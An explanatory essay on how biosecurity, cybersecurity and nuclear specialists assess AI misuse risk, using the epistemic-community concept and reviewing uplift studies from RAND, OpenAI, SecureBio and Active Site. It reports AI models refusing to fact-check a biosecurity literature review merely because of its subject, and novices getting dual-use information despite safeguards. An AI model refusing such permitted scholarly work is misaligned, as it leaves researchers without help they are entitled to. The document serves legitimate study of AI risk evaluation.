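# Biosecurity, cybersecurity and nuclear specialists in AI risk assessment

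## What an epistemic community is, and how to tell joining from consultation

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have asked specialists in biological weapons, computer security and nuclear weapons to judge how much AI models could help people do serious harm. These specialists trained in biosecurity, cybersecurity or nuclear security and safety before coming to AI. A virologist may write questions about laboratory work and mark a model's answers. A penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission, may have a model attack a simulated network. In September 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce announced an expert advisory board that, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute, spanned AI research and national security.

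Much of the work is red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary. Testers usually want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task (one with both legitimate and harmful ends) with an AI model than with the best tools they had before. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Developers then compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards, so a specialist's judgement can cost a company money.

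A virologist, penetration tester or weapons physicist who assesses an AI model may or may not become part of AI safety, meaning here the network of researchers, evaluators, funders and forums concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Whether they do affects how much weight to give their findings. Suppose that biologists and AI safety researchers both conclude that a model is dangerous. Their conclusions are two pieces of evidence if the biologists relied on their own tests, but closer to one if the biologists adopted the network's assumptions along with its funding.

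Whether a specialist has joined AI safety or is only being consulted depends on what she believes and whose standards she applies. Political science's concept of an epistemic community is a better tool for judging this than a simple definition of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines one such definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Because this definition classifies projects rather than people, a virologist would join the field as soon as she started work on such a project, whatever her beliefs or standards. The paper also argues that the definition is in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

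### Haas's four criteria

In the introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things. The first is a set of values, which give them a reason to act. The second is a set of causal beliefs about where a problem comes from, and therefore which policies would help. The third is notions of validity, the tests they use to decide whether a claim is sound. The fourth is a policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at the problem because they think this will improve human welfare.

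Expertise alone does not make a group an epistemic community. According to Haas, members of a profession share causal beliefs and a body of knowledge but have no common values beyond a professional code. Members of an interest group share values but not an understanding of causes. Economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians, who promote particular policies based on a particular theory, may be an epistemic community within it. By the same reasoning, virology and penetration testing are professions, so only particular virologists and testers can "join" an epistemic community.

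Haas also proposed that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would keep arguing its case. His example is whaling, where the scientists studying whales stood apart from both the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who campaigned against it. Haas states this test in the conditional, and it is fair to doubt that any community with salaries and funders to protect would fully pass.

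Haas also observed that members of epistemic communities often form short-term alliances with outside professionals, a point that bears directly on AI. When governments were trying to control pollution in the Mediterranean, several groups of natural scientists worked with the community of ecologists pressing for controls. They shared some, but not all, of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns. An observer who looked only at joint projects could not have told the allies from the members.

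Haas also holds that an epistemic community's tests of valid knowledge are internal to it. Outsiders may accept that the experts have such tests but be unable to apply or even recognise them. A minister who hears an AI safety researcher and a biologist agree therefore cannot tell whether the two used the same test, or whether one borrowed the other's.

Haas did not require members to be scientists, and the special issue also covered economists and engineers. Later scholars applied the concept more narrowly, and Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on it had been limited to groups of scientists. There is therefore little precedent for applying it to security testers, many of whom hold no scientific post and are respected as experts because of the systems they have broken into.

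### The nuclear strategists as an earlier case

The nuclear field, one of the older security fields, has been an epistemic community. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the idea of nuclear arms control to a group of American experts who developed it in the 1950s and 1960s. Some were physicists and engineers, often with experience in the wartime weapons and radar laboratories. Others were economists and mathematicians, several of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. The US government used their ideas as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their defences against each other's missiles.

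Haas's four criteria fit the group fairly well. Its shared value was the avoidance of nuclear war. Its central causal belief was that defences would not save anyone if the other side simply built more weapons. In a passage that Adler quotes, the electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner recalled reaching this view while directing the staff of a government study of civil and military defence. The work convinced him that no scale of defence could prevent an enormous loss of life so long as the Soviet Union tried to match the American effort. The strategists' tests of validity were game theory and quantitative studies of how vulnerable bombers and missiles were to attack. Their policy enterprise was negotiated limits on weapons.

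They had no nuclear war between two armed powers to study. Adler's point is that, for want of one, political leaders formed their expectations from theories and models, which carried authority because they looked scientific and technical. People who worry about catastrophic AI are in a similar position, and some have noticed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that recommends Adler's article, and borrows its title, *The emergence of cooperation*, describes the strategists as in many ways similar to the forum's own community. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources; AI safety drew much of its early money and membership from it.)

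The case also shows how loose an epistemic community can be. Adler found that the arms controllers were several factions with common ground against shared rivals. Some of the scientists would have preferred outright disarmament and supported arms control as a temporary measure. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's creators and supporters served three different aims with it: disarmament, stability between the powers, and military advantage. Only stability was the theorists' own aim. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the leading theorists, thought the 1972 agreements served stability well, but by 1985, as the historian James Cameron recounts, he was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Support for a policy is therefore poor evidence of shared belief. A weapons physicist who favours testing AI models before release may have reasons that no AI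 safety researcher would recognise.

### AI safety as an epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argued in 2024 that there is an epistemic community for the specialists to join. They used the term a little more loosely than Haas, to mean a community with clearly defined values and methods of producing knowledge. In their account, its founding ideas are effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The members have since spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the ideas a steady route into public debate.

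Ahmed and her colleagues identified four sites where the community produces knowledge. Web forums and career advice bring people in and tell them which problems matter. Forecasting turns beliefs about future AI into dates and probabilities that others can cite. AI safety research, much of it published online before peer review, supplies technical results. Prize competitions pay people to work on problems the organisers have chosen. A biologist can enter a prize competition or give a forecast on request without changing her beliefs, but she makes a larger commitment if a career adviser persuades her to change jobs.

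Sociologists have described the same field differently. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper of August 2026, treats AI safety as a space between fields and a "trading zone", where groups can exchange results and credentials without agreeing on everything those results mean. Its evidence comes from safety experiments, job advertisements and a map of who publishes with whom, in which people with hybrid credentials connect universities to companies. If this description is right, the specialists may never have to choose between inside and outside, since much of the field consists of people who are partly both. The two descriptions can both hold, because a trading zone may have an epistemic community at its centre. An observer should then try to measure how far the specialist is from that centre.

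Critics say that the core of the AI safety community is too closed. Celia Ford's late 2025 article in Transformer, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, describes a small group concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area whose members fund, employ, befriend and sometimes marry one another. Many publish on their own forums because academic review is slow. The Alignment Forum is the more selective of these, and researchers must win the trust of existing members to join; working professionally on AI alignment is not enough. Ford grants that the arrangement is fast and that the discussion is often good, but she worries that claims escape scrutiny. She cites researchers who compare some recent work on scheming by AI models to ape language studies from about fifty years ago, in which enthusiastic investigators read too much into what the animals did.

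Ford's criticism appeared in a publication with financial ties to the field. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on advanced AI. Ford's examples come from research on how to align and interpret models, and hardly cover tests for misuse, where biologists and security testers do most of their work. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made a more political criticism, arguing that the field had traditionally excluded the public by design. Ford's complaint matters more here because people from older fields might improve AI safety's standards of evidence if those are weak, but might never get close enough to try if entry depends on trust among friends.

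### What the three older fields count as evidence

Every field has epistemic norms, which are working rules for when its members may accept, share or challenge a claim. The norms of biosecurity, cybersecurity and the nuclear field differ from one another as much as they differ from those of AI safety.

Biosecurity specialists have few attacks to study, so they lean on the history of weapons programmes. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on its programme over decades. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists and still failed in its attempts with biological agents. Many specialists conclude that written instructions are only part of what an attacker needs. The rest is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put in writing, though how high a barrier it remains once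 an AI model can coach a beginner is in dispute. The field also restrains itself from publishing. An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, and in December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments on bird flu, before it recommended publication of revised papers the following March. A biologist's report on an AI model may for the same reason give a verdict and keep back the questions behind it. (The phrase "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writing also helped to found AI safety, so traffic between the two fields is older than the present contracts.)

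In cybersecurity, the evidence that counts is a working demonstration. Someone who claims to have found a flaw in a program must usually show that an attacker could exploit it, and others can then repeat the attack on their own machines. The finder then tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and publishes. Secrecy is temporary, which is close to the reverse of the biologists' practice. Demonstration suits AI testing well, since a model either gets into the test network or does not, and the test makes no one ill. A successful attack proves that the attack is possible under the test conditions, but a failed one proves little, because a better tester might have got more out of the same model.

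Nuclear specialists work under classification. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret as soon as it exists, whoever produces it, so the people best able to judge a model's answers can explain their judgement only to others with clearance. Nuclear specialists also focus on materials. A weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make and are counted by inspectors. A specialist who regards this as the main obstacle will be less alarmed than a biologist would be by a model that gives out dangerous information. Nuclear safety engineers break an accident down into the failures that would have to combine to cause it, and assign a probability to each.

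The same AI test can therefore satisfy specialists in one field but not those in another. A model's exam score is weak evidence to a biologist who thinks the hard part is the laboratory work. A security tester may distrust a report that no outsider can reproduce, but a weapons physicist may be able to offer only reports of that kind.

### Joining, importing norms and outside consultation

There are three ways in which a specialist's work on AI can turn out. They can overlap, and each leaves different traces.

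A specialist joins the AI safety network when she comes to share its values, causal beliefs, tests of knowledge and policy aims. Haas suggested looking for members among experts whose names recur on lists of delegates and among those who draft background papers, then reading their publications, testimony, speeches and interviews to find out what they believe. For AI, the corresponding signs are a series of jobs at AI safety organisations, research questions she chose herself, articles on the network's forums, and public argument for its policies. The strongest sign is taking positions on dangers outside her training. Pay is a weaker guide than one might expect. Haas mentions corporate atmospheric scientists who stuck to their scientific beliefs against their employer's immediate economic interest.

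Specialists can also change the network without entering it. Importing norms means that AI safety researchers and AI companies adopt an older field's rules of evidence. This shows in their procedures, regardless of what the specialists believe. A developer might add a comparison group that works without the model, or agree before a security test on which systems and actions are in scope. Such rules are easy to adopt when nothing is at stake, so a more convincing sign is that a company follows one even when the result embarrasses it, or that AI safety researchers invoke one against a colleague's claim. It is often uncertain where a rule came from, though. Comparison groups are used throughout experimental science, and a machine-learning researcher may have learned about them in a statistics course rather than from a biologist.

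Outside consultation is probably what most people imagine when they read that a company "worked with experts". The client sets the question and decides what to publish. The specialist answers within her own competence, takes a fee or goes back to her government post, and expresses no view on the rest of AI safety. Her advice may be excellent, but the client can misuse it. Haas noted that decision makers sometimes want experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and that they can later point to the advice to spread the blame if things go wrong. But he added that experts whom officials call in for political reasons may end up moving policy towards goals that the officials never had in mind.

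Specialists can join a new epistemic community without leaving their old one. The physicists who shaped arms control remained physicists, and a biosecurity specialist can keep her standing among biologists while attending AI safety workshops and believing much of what she hears there. Importing norms from one community to another may even require people who belong to both, since somebody has to know both sets of rules well enough to see where they conflict.

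Agreement about one danger does not imply agreement about another. AI safety researchers worry about misuse, in which a person intends harm and a model helps, and about loss of control, in which an AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. These worries rest on different causal beliefs. A virologist's training equips her to judge whether a model's advice would help somebody culture a virus, but gives her almost no basis for judging whether a future system would deceive its developers. She can think the biological danger is urgent and the idea of loss of control is absurd without contradicting herself, just as the scientists who helped the Mediterranean ecologists did not have to share all their beliefs.

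Experts who have said little about AI will be the hardest to classify. Haas's method depends on what experts have said and written, but a consultant under a confidentiality agreement or a weapons physicist with a security clearance may have put nothing on record about AI. Their silence could mean full agreement, contempt, or that nobody has asked them.

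## Written tests of biological knowledge, from hired consultants to SecureBio

Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, began testing large language models for their developers in February 2023. Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that the AI company Anthropic had approached the firm first. He assigned the work to staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, who wrote several dozen questions about what an attacker would need to know, from choosing a biological agent to releasing it.

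A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the team asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time. The team also asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the result depended largely on when the study was done. A year earlier, his team would probably have called the risk low, and a year later, models that could truly help an attacker might already be available.

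Formally, Gryphon was an outside consultant. Anthropic set the task, and Casagrande told the senators only what he could share publicly. But a test run by his own staff, on model versions that the developers helped to provide, had convinced him of a belief central to AI safety, that models improve too fast for their present mistakes to be very reassuring. Gryphon also broadened Anthropic's question about which kinds of misuse models should be trained not to assist. It held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, and the workshops' list included, besides weapons, the collapse of an ecosystem, harm to an ethnic minority's quality of life, and the recovery of text that censors had removed from sensitive papers. Casagrande said he wanted to keep people from viewing AI safety "with a narrow lens".

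Gryphon's question lists had no comparison group, as Casagrande acknowledged, so they could not measure uplift. The essay *Propaganda or Science*, posted to one of AI safety's own forums, made the same complaint more angrily about the papers that advocates of restricting open models were citing. It proposed taking such evidence seriously only if the model provides information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and if the lack of that information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. According to the essay, Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the bad papers. So some of the network's own readers, as well as biologists, were already calling for a control group.

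### Two planning studies with control groups

The RAND Corporation, where several of the nuclear strategists had worked, ran a study with a control group in 2023. RAND chose the question, paid for the work out of gifts and its own income, and published the results itself in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Mouton, Lucas and Guest, who wrote the report, had doctorates in aeronautical engineering, political science and social statistics. Biologists took part mainly as players and judges. Gryphon helped design the study and supplied 18 of the 45 players.

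The players worked in teams of three, and each team acted as a group of attackers in one of four scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe in one scenario and a private military company in another. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others each had the internet and one of two language models, which RAND did not name. In addition to these 12 main teams, RAND included three with different mixes of skills.

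Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, each scored the plans alone from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). At a two-day meeting, those who had given each plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, the others added comments, and everyone scored again. RAND then combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a measure of viability, using the geometric mean √(B × O) on the view that an attack fails if either half fails. A plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give.

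Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value for this 0.22-point difference was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. With so few teams, though, the study could have detected only a large effect. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are consistent with model access doing anything from lowering scores by more than a point to raising them by about three-quarters of a point.

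Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had access to a model. The best plan, at 5.24, came from an extra team skilled at getting models to bypass their safeguards, but its members had done well mainly by reading published research carefully. Only four specialists scored their plan, without the discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. One of the two models refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The study therefore measured models with their safeguards working, which is the right way to test a public product but doesn't test the model's knowledge well.

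Gryphon's account of the experiment was more worrying than RAND's. In December 2023, a month before RAND published its final report, Casagrande told the senators that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the science. He called the finding preliminary. In the final report, the teams with one model equalled or beat the internet-only teams on operations in all four scenarios, but the teams with the other model scored lower in two of them. RAND's main finding was that there was no significant difference in viability.

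The same winter, OpenAI published its own study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which it ran with Gryphon's help. The 100 participants worked alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The students used the ordinary version, while the experts had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, and they used it in a guarded room without their phones.

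Gryphon's specialists wrote the five tasks and the marking scheme, and a Gryphon virologist did the first marking without knowing who had used the model. A second outside expert confirmed the marks. OpenAI supplied the model, set 8 out of 10 as the level of accuracy that would concern it, and published the results on its website, with Gryphon's chair among the authors. The specialists also brought biosecurity's habits of secrecy to the company's research. Participants signed confidentiality agreements, OpenAI kept the tasks and marking scheme secret as information hazards, and each task concerned a different agent so that nobody would learn the whole route to any one weapon.

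Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy, on a ten-point scale, than experts without it. The gain for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about one false positive, so the correction makes the threshold for each test stricter. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the experts' gain would have been significant if the company had tested only total accuracy. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this correction was the critics' main objection.

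The dispute was over whether it is worse to report an effect that does not exist or to miss one that does. Scientists usually guard against the first error. OpenAI argued that the second is more dangerous in safety work, because the warning system then fails, but it applied the stricter test anyway. The company also could not say how large a gain would be dangerous. Biologists had no agreed answer either, because their field had never needed to measure how much a search engine helps a terrorist.

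Walsh also saw a dilemma over who should fund these studies. A company that funds research into its own product has a conflict of interest, but a non-profit or a university may not get access to unreleased or modified models. RAND, for example, kept control of its question and findings but had to test a model that refused to answer, whereas OpenAI could remove the refusals because it owned the model.

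The models tested in both studies are now several generations old, so neither result is good evidence about a current model. The design lasted, with its comparison group and its expert markers who, in OpenAI's case, could not see who had used the model. But it was slow and expensive. OpenAI complained of the cost of participants, software and security, and a company that releases several models a year could hardly repeat the study for each one, so developers needed a test they could run on a new model in an afternoon.

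### SecureBio and the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation co-founded by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds tests for AI developers as part of its work. Jasper Götting and colleagues published its best-known test, the *Virology Capabilities Test*, in 2025. The test has 322 questions drawn from the contributions of dozens of virologists with doctorates.

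The questions are about troubleshooting. Typically a virologist describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with an image, and asks what could explain it or what to do next. The writers aimed for problems that matter in practice and have no answer on the internet. They wanted to test tacit knowledge, as far as a written question can.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes several such tests. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the candidate must pick out all the true ones, with no credit for a partly correct answer. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question once in 1,024.

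SecureBio measured human performance by giving virologists questions from their own sub-areas, since a specialist in one family of viruses may know little about growing another. The virologists had not seen the questions before. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use anything except language models and colleagues. On average they got 22.1 percent right. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, got 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the virologists on questions from their own sub-areas.

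The experts' low score partly reflects strict marking, which requires every statement in a question to be judged correctly. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74 percent of the time, independently of the others. She will get the whole question right about 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵). By the same calculation, o3's score of 43.8 percent corresponds to judging about 85 percent of statements correctly. Real statements are not independent and their number varies, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that o3 was moderately better than the virologists at judging a statement and that the marking turned this into a score twice as high.

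A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, record it properly and realise which details matter. The test does not measure these skills, because each question supplies a clean description written by an expert. It also leaves out buying materials, finding equipment and carrying out the advice by hand. A model may therefore give better advice than most virologists and still be of limited use to someone who does not know what to ask.

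### Putting novices in front of the tests

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's score carries over to beginners who use it. The team was led from the AI data company Scale AI and included seven SecureBio researchers. They recruited people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them tasks from eight biology test sets. These included the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another SecureBio test, in which candidates must choose every correct statement. Participants did all the work on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

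In one group, ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, switching between working with and without models so that each served as their own control. In the other, 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience did longer tasks that involved writing code, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. Participants with access could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4, and could check one model's answers against another's. The controls could use the internet but not AI. Earlier uplift studies had usually tested one model at a time, which is less realistic because an attacker could use them all.

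Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored about four times as high. Experts using only the internet had completed four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. Almost nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dual-use relevance despite the models' safeguards.

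These effects are much larger than those RAND or OpenAI had found. Better models probably explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed. Writing a plan for a whole attack, as in 2023, is too unlike answering exam questions, as in 2025, for the gap between the results to measure progress. All-or-nothing marking also produces large ratios when the starting score is low. If each question has five statements and a novice must judge all of them correctly, she could raise her score from 5 to 20 percent by improving her accuracy on single statements from 55 to 72 percent.

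The study also has ordinary experimental weaknesses. Much of the written data comes from only ten people, who inevitably knew whether they were using AI. A few participants found some questions from two of the public tests online. The people who collected the data had no access to the answers to the unpublished tests and did not see the results until collection was over, a sensible precaution like OpenAI's blind marking. I don't expect these weaknesses to account for a fourfold difference.

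The models often did better alone than the novices using them. Participants failed to get the models' best answers or didn't trust them. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it helps a beginner, at least until beginners get better at using it. Stronger models have since replaced those in the study, and the leading ones now score far higher than the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test and also outscore human experts on similar tests.

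### Ruling risk out and ruling it in

A high score on these tests is harder to interpret than a low one. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests used by eight AI developers. They argued that a model that does badly probably adds little danger, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, because the questions omit so much of the real task. Aidan Peppin and colleagues had been more sceptical in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024). They found the existing research young, often speculative and limited in its methods, and saw no immediate risk from the models of the time.

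Ho and Berg considered SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three public tests that developers used most. In LAB-Bench, models have to spot errors planted in published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thought the third test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, resembled a science quiz. But even SecureBio's test could not answer sceptics' objections that laboratory work depends on manual skill and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

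Ho and Berg did not find these objections decisive. They noted that virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses do not usually focus on manual skill, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg thought the evidence that models could help amateurs make weapons was weak, yet largely agreed with Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic had said only that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. Under this rule, a company adds safeguards when its tests can no longer prove that a model is safe, even if they do not prove that it is dangerous.

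A low score is reassuring only if the model tries to answer and the testers know how to get the best from it. RAND's refusing model would have done badly on any exam about pathogens, regardless of its knowledge. Zhang and colleagues likewise scored refusals as zero when they ran models alone on one of the virology tasks. Once every leading model passes, the test can no longer provide reassurance, which is the one use its critics and makers agree on. A harder test restores that use for a while.

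SecureBio's researchers have addressed part of the criticism by changing the experiment. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model's answers to single questions could understate or overstate what a person can do with it, so they studied novices to find out. Their study shows that novices can get the knowledge from a model, but not that they could then do the work. Showing that requires a trial in a real laboratory, which Active Site has since run. Neither kind of study tests whether an attacker could get the equipment.

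### How close SecureBio is to AI safety

SecureBio has many signs of belonging to the AI safety network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-authored its Virology Capabilities Test. Open Philanthropy, the network's largest funder, has given SecureBio grants. When Ho and Berg published their criticism of the test, they thanked three SecureBio researchers for comments, alongside Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

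SecureBio's tests also regularly appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its risks. This gives SecureBio more influence than Gryphon had, because it sets questions for developers instead of answering a client's. Its influence is limited because a developer can run the test itself, decide which scores to publish and explain what they mean. Ho and Berg suggest that readers might put more trust in outside testers, including SecureBio, since companies have an incentive to test or report too little. Readers would still have to take into account SecureBio's working relationships with the same companies.

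Shared beliefs are harder to establish. SecureBio and AI safety researchers both want to prevent catastrophes, and both think AI could make a deliberate pandemic easier to cause. But a biosecurity specialist could have reached that view independently of AI safety, and Götting and colleagues proposed a remedy from their own field, which was to extend the existing rules for dual-use research in the life sciences to models that can troubleshoot virology. By Haas's criteria, SecureBio shares the network's values and its beliefs about misuse, and has supplied some of the network's tests of validity. Its virology test has no bearing on loss of control, however, and can't show whether its staff share the network's other beliefs.

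The virologists who wrote and answered those questions are further removed from the network. Writing a question about a failed experiment doesn't require any particular view of AI, and their scores would mean the same if they all thought AI safety was nonsense. This part of the evidence depends least on the network's assumptions, although SecureBio chose what to ask and how to mark the answers.

Some biosecurity specialists are building a separate field around AI. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes spending about 15 years in and around biodefence, partly at a US government contractor, before returning to the University of Virginia to help build a research programme on AI and biosecurity. The literature review, which began as a primer for new members of his laboratory, is mostly about the gap between what the tests measure and an estimate of real risk.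 It draws on AI safety evaluators, public health centres and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, without giving priority to any of them. Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check the manuscript, but nearly every model he used refused because of the subject, so he checked it himself.

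## The Active Site laboratory trial and the dispute over tacit knowledge

Scholars of biological weapons were debating the value of written instructions long before language models could provide them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who trained as an economist and teaches biodefence at George Mason University, and Kathleen Vogel, who has studied how laboratory skills pass between scientists, hold that written information is a small part of making a biological weapon. If they are right, a model that beats virologists on a written test may still be of little use to a terrorist. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested a version of this claim by giving 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI models and the rest with only the internet.

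### What past weapons programmes suggest

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former members of the American and Soviet weapons programmes, from technicians to managers. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says the Americans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons. At Vector, a virus institute the Soviet Union founded in the 1970s, leading virologists spent about five years learning weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them.

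Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's clearest case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet anthrax weapon. She writes that the Russian institute that designed it sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff could not make the weapon from them. The designers had to come and work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment and conditions took another three years, for a total of five, and the weapon the plant finally produced differed from the original.

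Vogel found something similar in civilian science when she studied the New York laboratory that had synthesised poliovirus in the early 2000s. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's retelling, a researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning to prepare one ingredient of the experiment, although the method was not secret. He could do it by the end of his stay but failed when he tried again at home, perhaps because the water was different.

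On this view, some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it; some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up; and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. It is therefore more than a set of tips that someone could write down. A secret programme would struggle to build up any of it, because people trying to avoid detection tend to keep colleagues apart.

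If the argument holds for AI, beginners would get stuck in the laboratory even when a model's instructions are correct. They would also fail to notice when the instructions are wrong, because they lack the knowledge needed to judge them. Experts should get more out of a model, but they would still have to test its suggestions in the laboratory.

The historical evidence is limited because it comes from a handful of programmes, mostly through the memories of people who worked in them. Those programmes were also meant to produce reliable weapons in quantity, which a small group with lower standards might not need. The staff at Stepnogorsk had only paper documents to consult, whereas a model can answer a follow-up question or interpret a photograph. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells of a former Soviet scientist who assured her that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon, but changed his mind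 after she asked him to go through the stages one at a time. His change of mind is a good reason to distrust specialists' snap judgements about AI, although asking an expert to list obstacles will naturally draw attention to them.

Other scholars think the barrier is lower. In a paper written before the current argument about language models, James Revill and Jefferson took a middle position, arguing that information technology had partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025) went much further in their RAND Corporation paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security, and that language models can describe in words what a technical project needs to succeed. Their main example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical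 syntheses to make a bomb in 2011. However, he was working with chemicals, and much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case rests on the unpredictability of living organisms.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A few researchers had already tried experiments. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues describe a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted an exercise with common bacteria. Some had an AI reasoning model, and the others had only the internet. But the public studies of hands-on work before 2026 were short or had ten or fewer participants.

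*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's much larger trial. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Half studied some branch of biology, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the group with LLMs and 76 to the group without.

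The participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or protocol. Staff told them what to produce, and they worked out the rest, including which supplies to request from a list that contained irrelevant items. Both groups could read online forums but could not post or email anyone for help. The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety classifiers, which are models that sort conversations into categories such as harmless and concerning. The trial therefore avoided the refusals that had hampered RAND's 2023 planning study.

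Participants attempted five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, Active Site used only low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people in each group who completed all three. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

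Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
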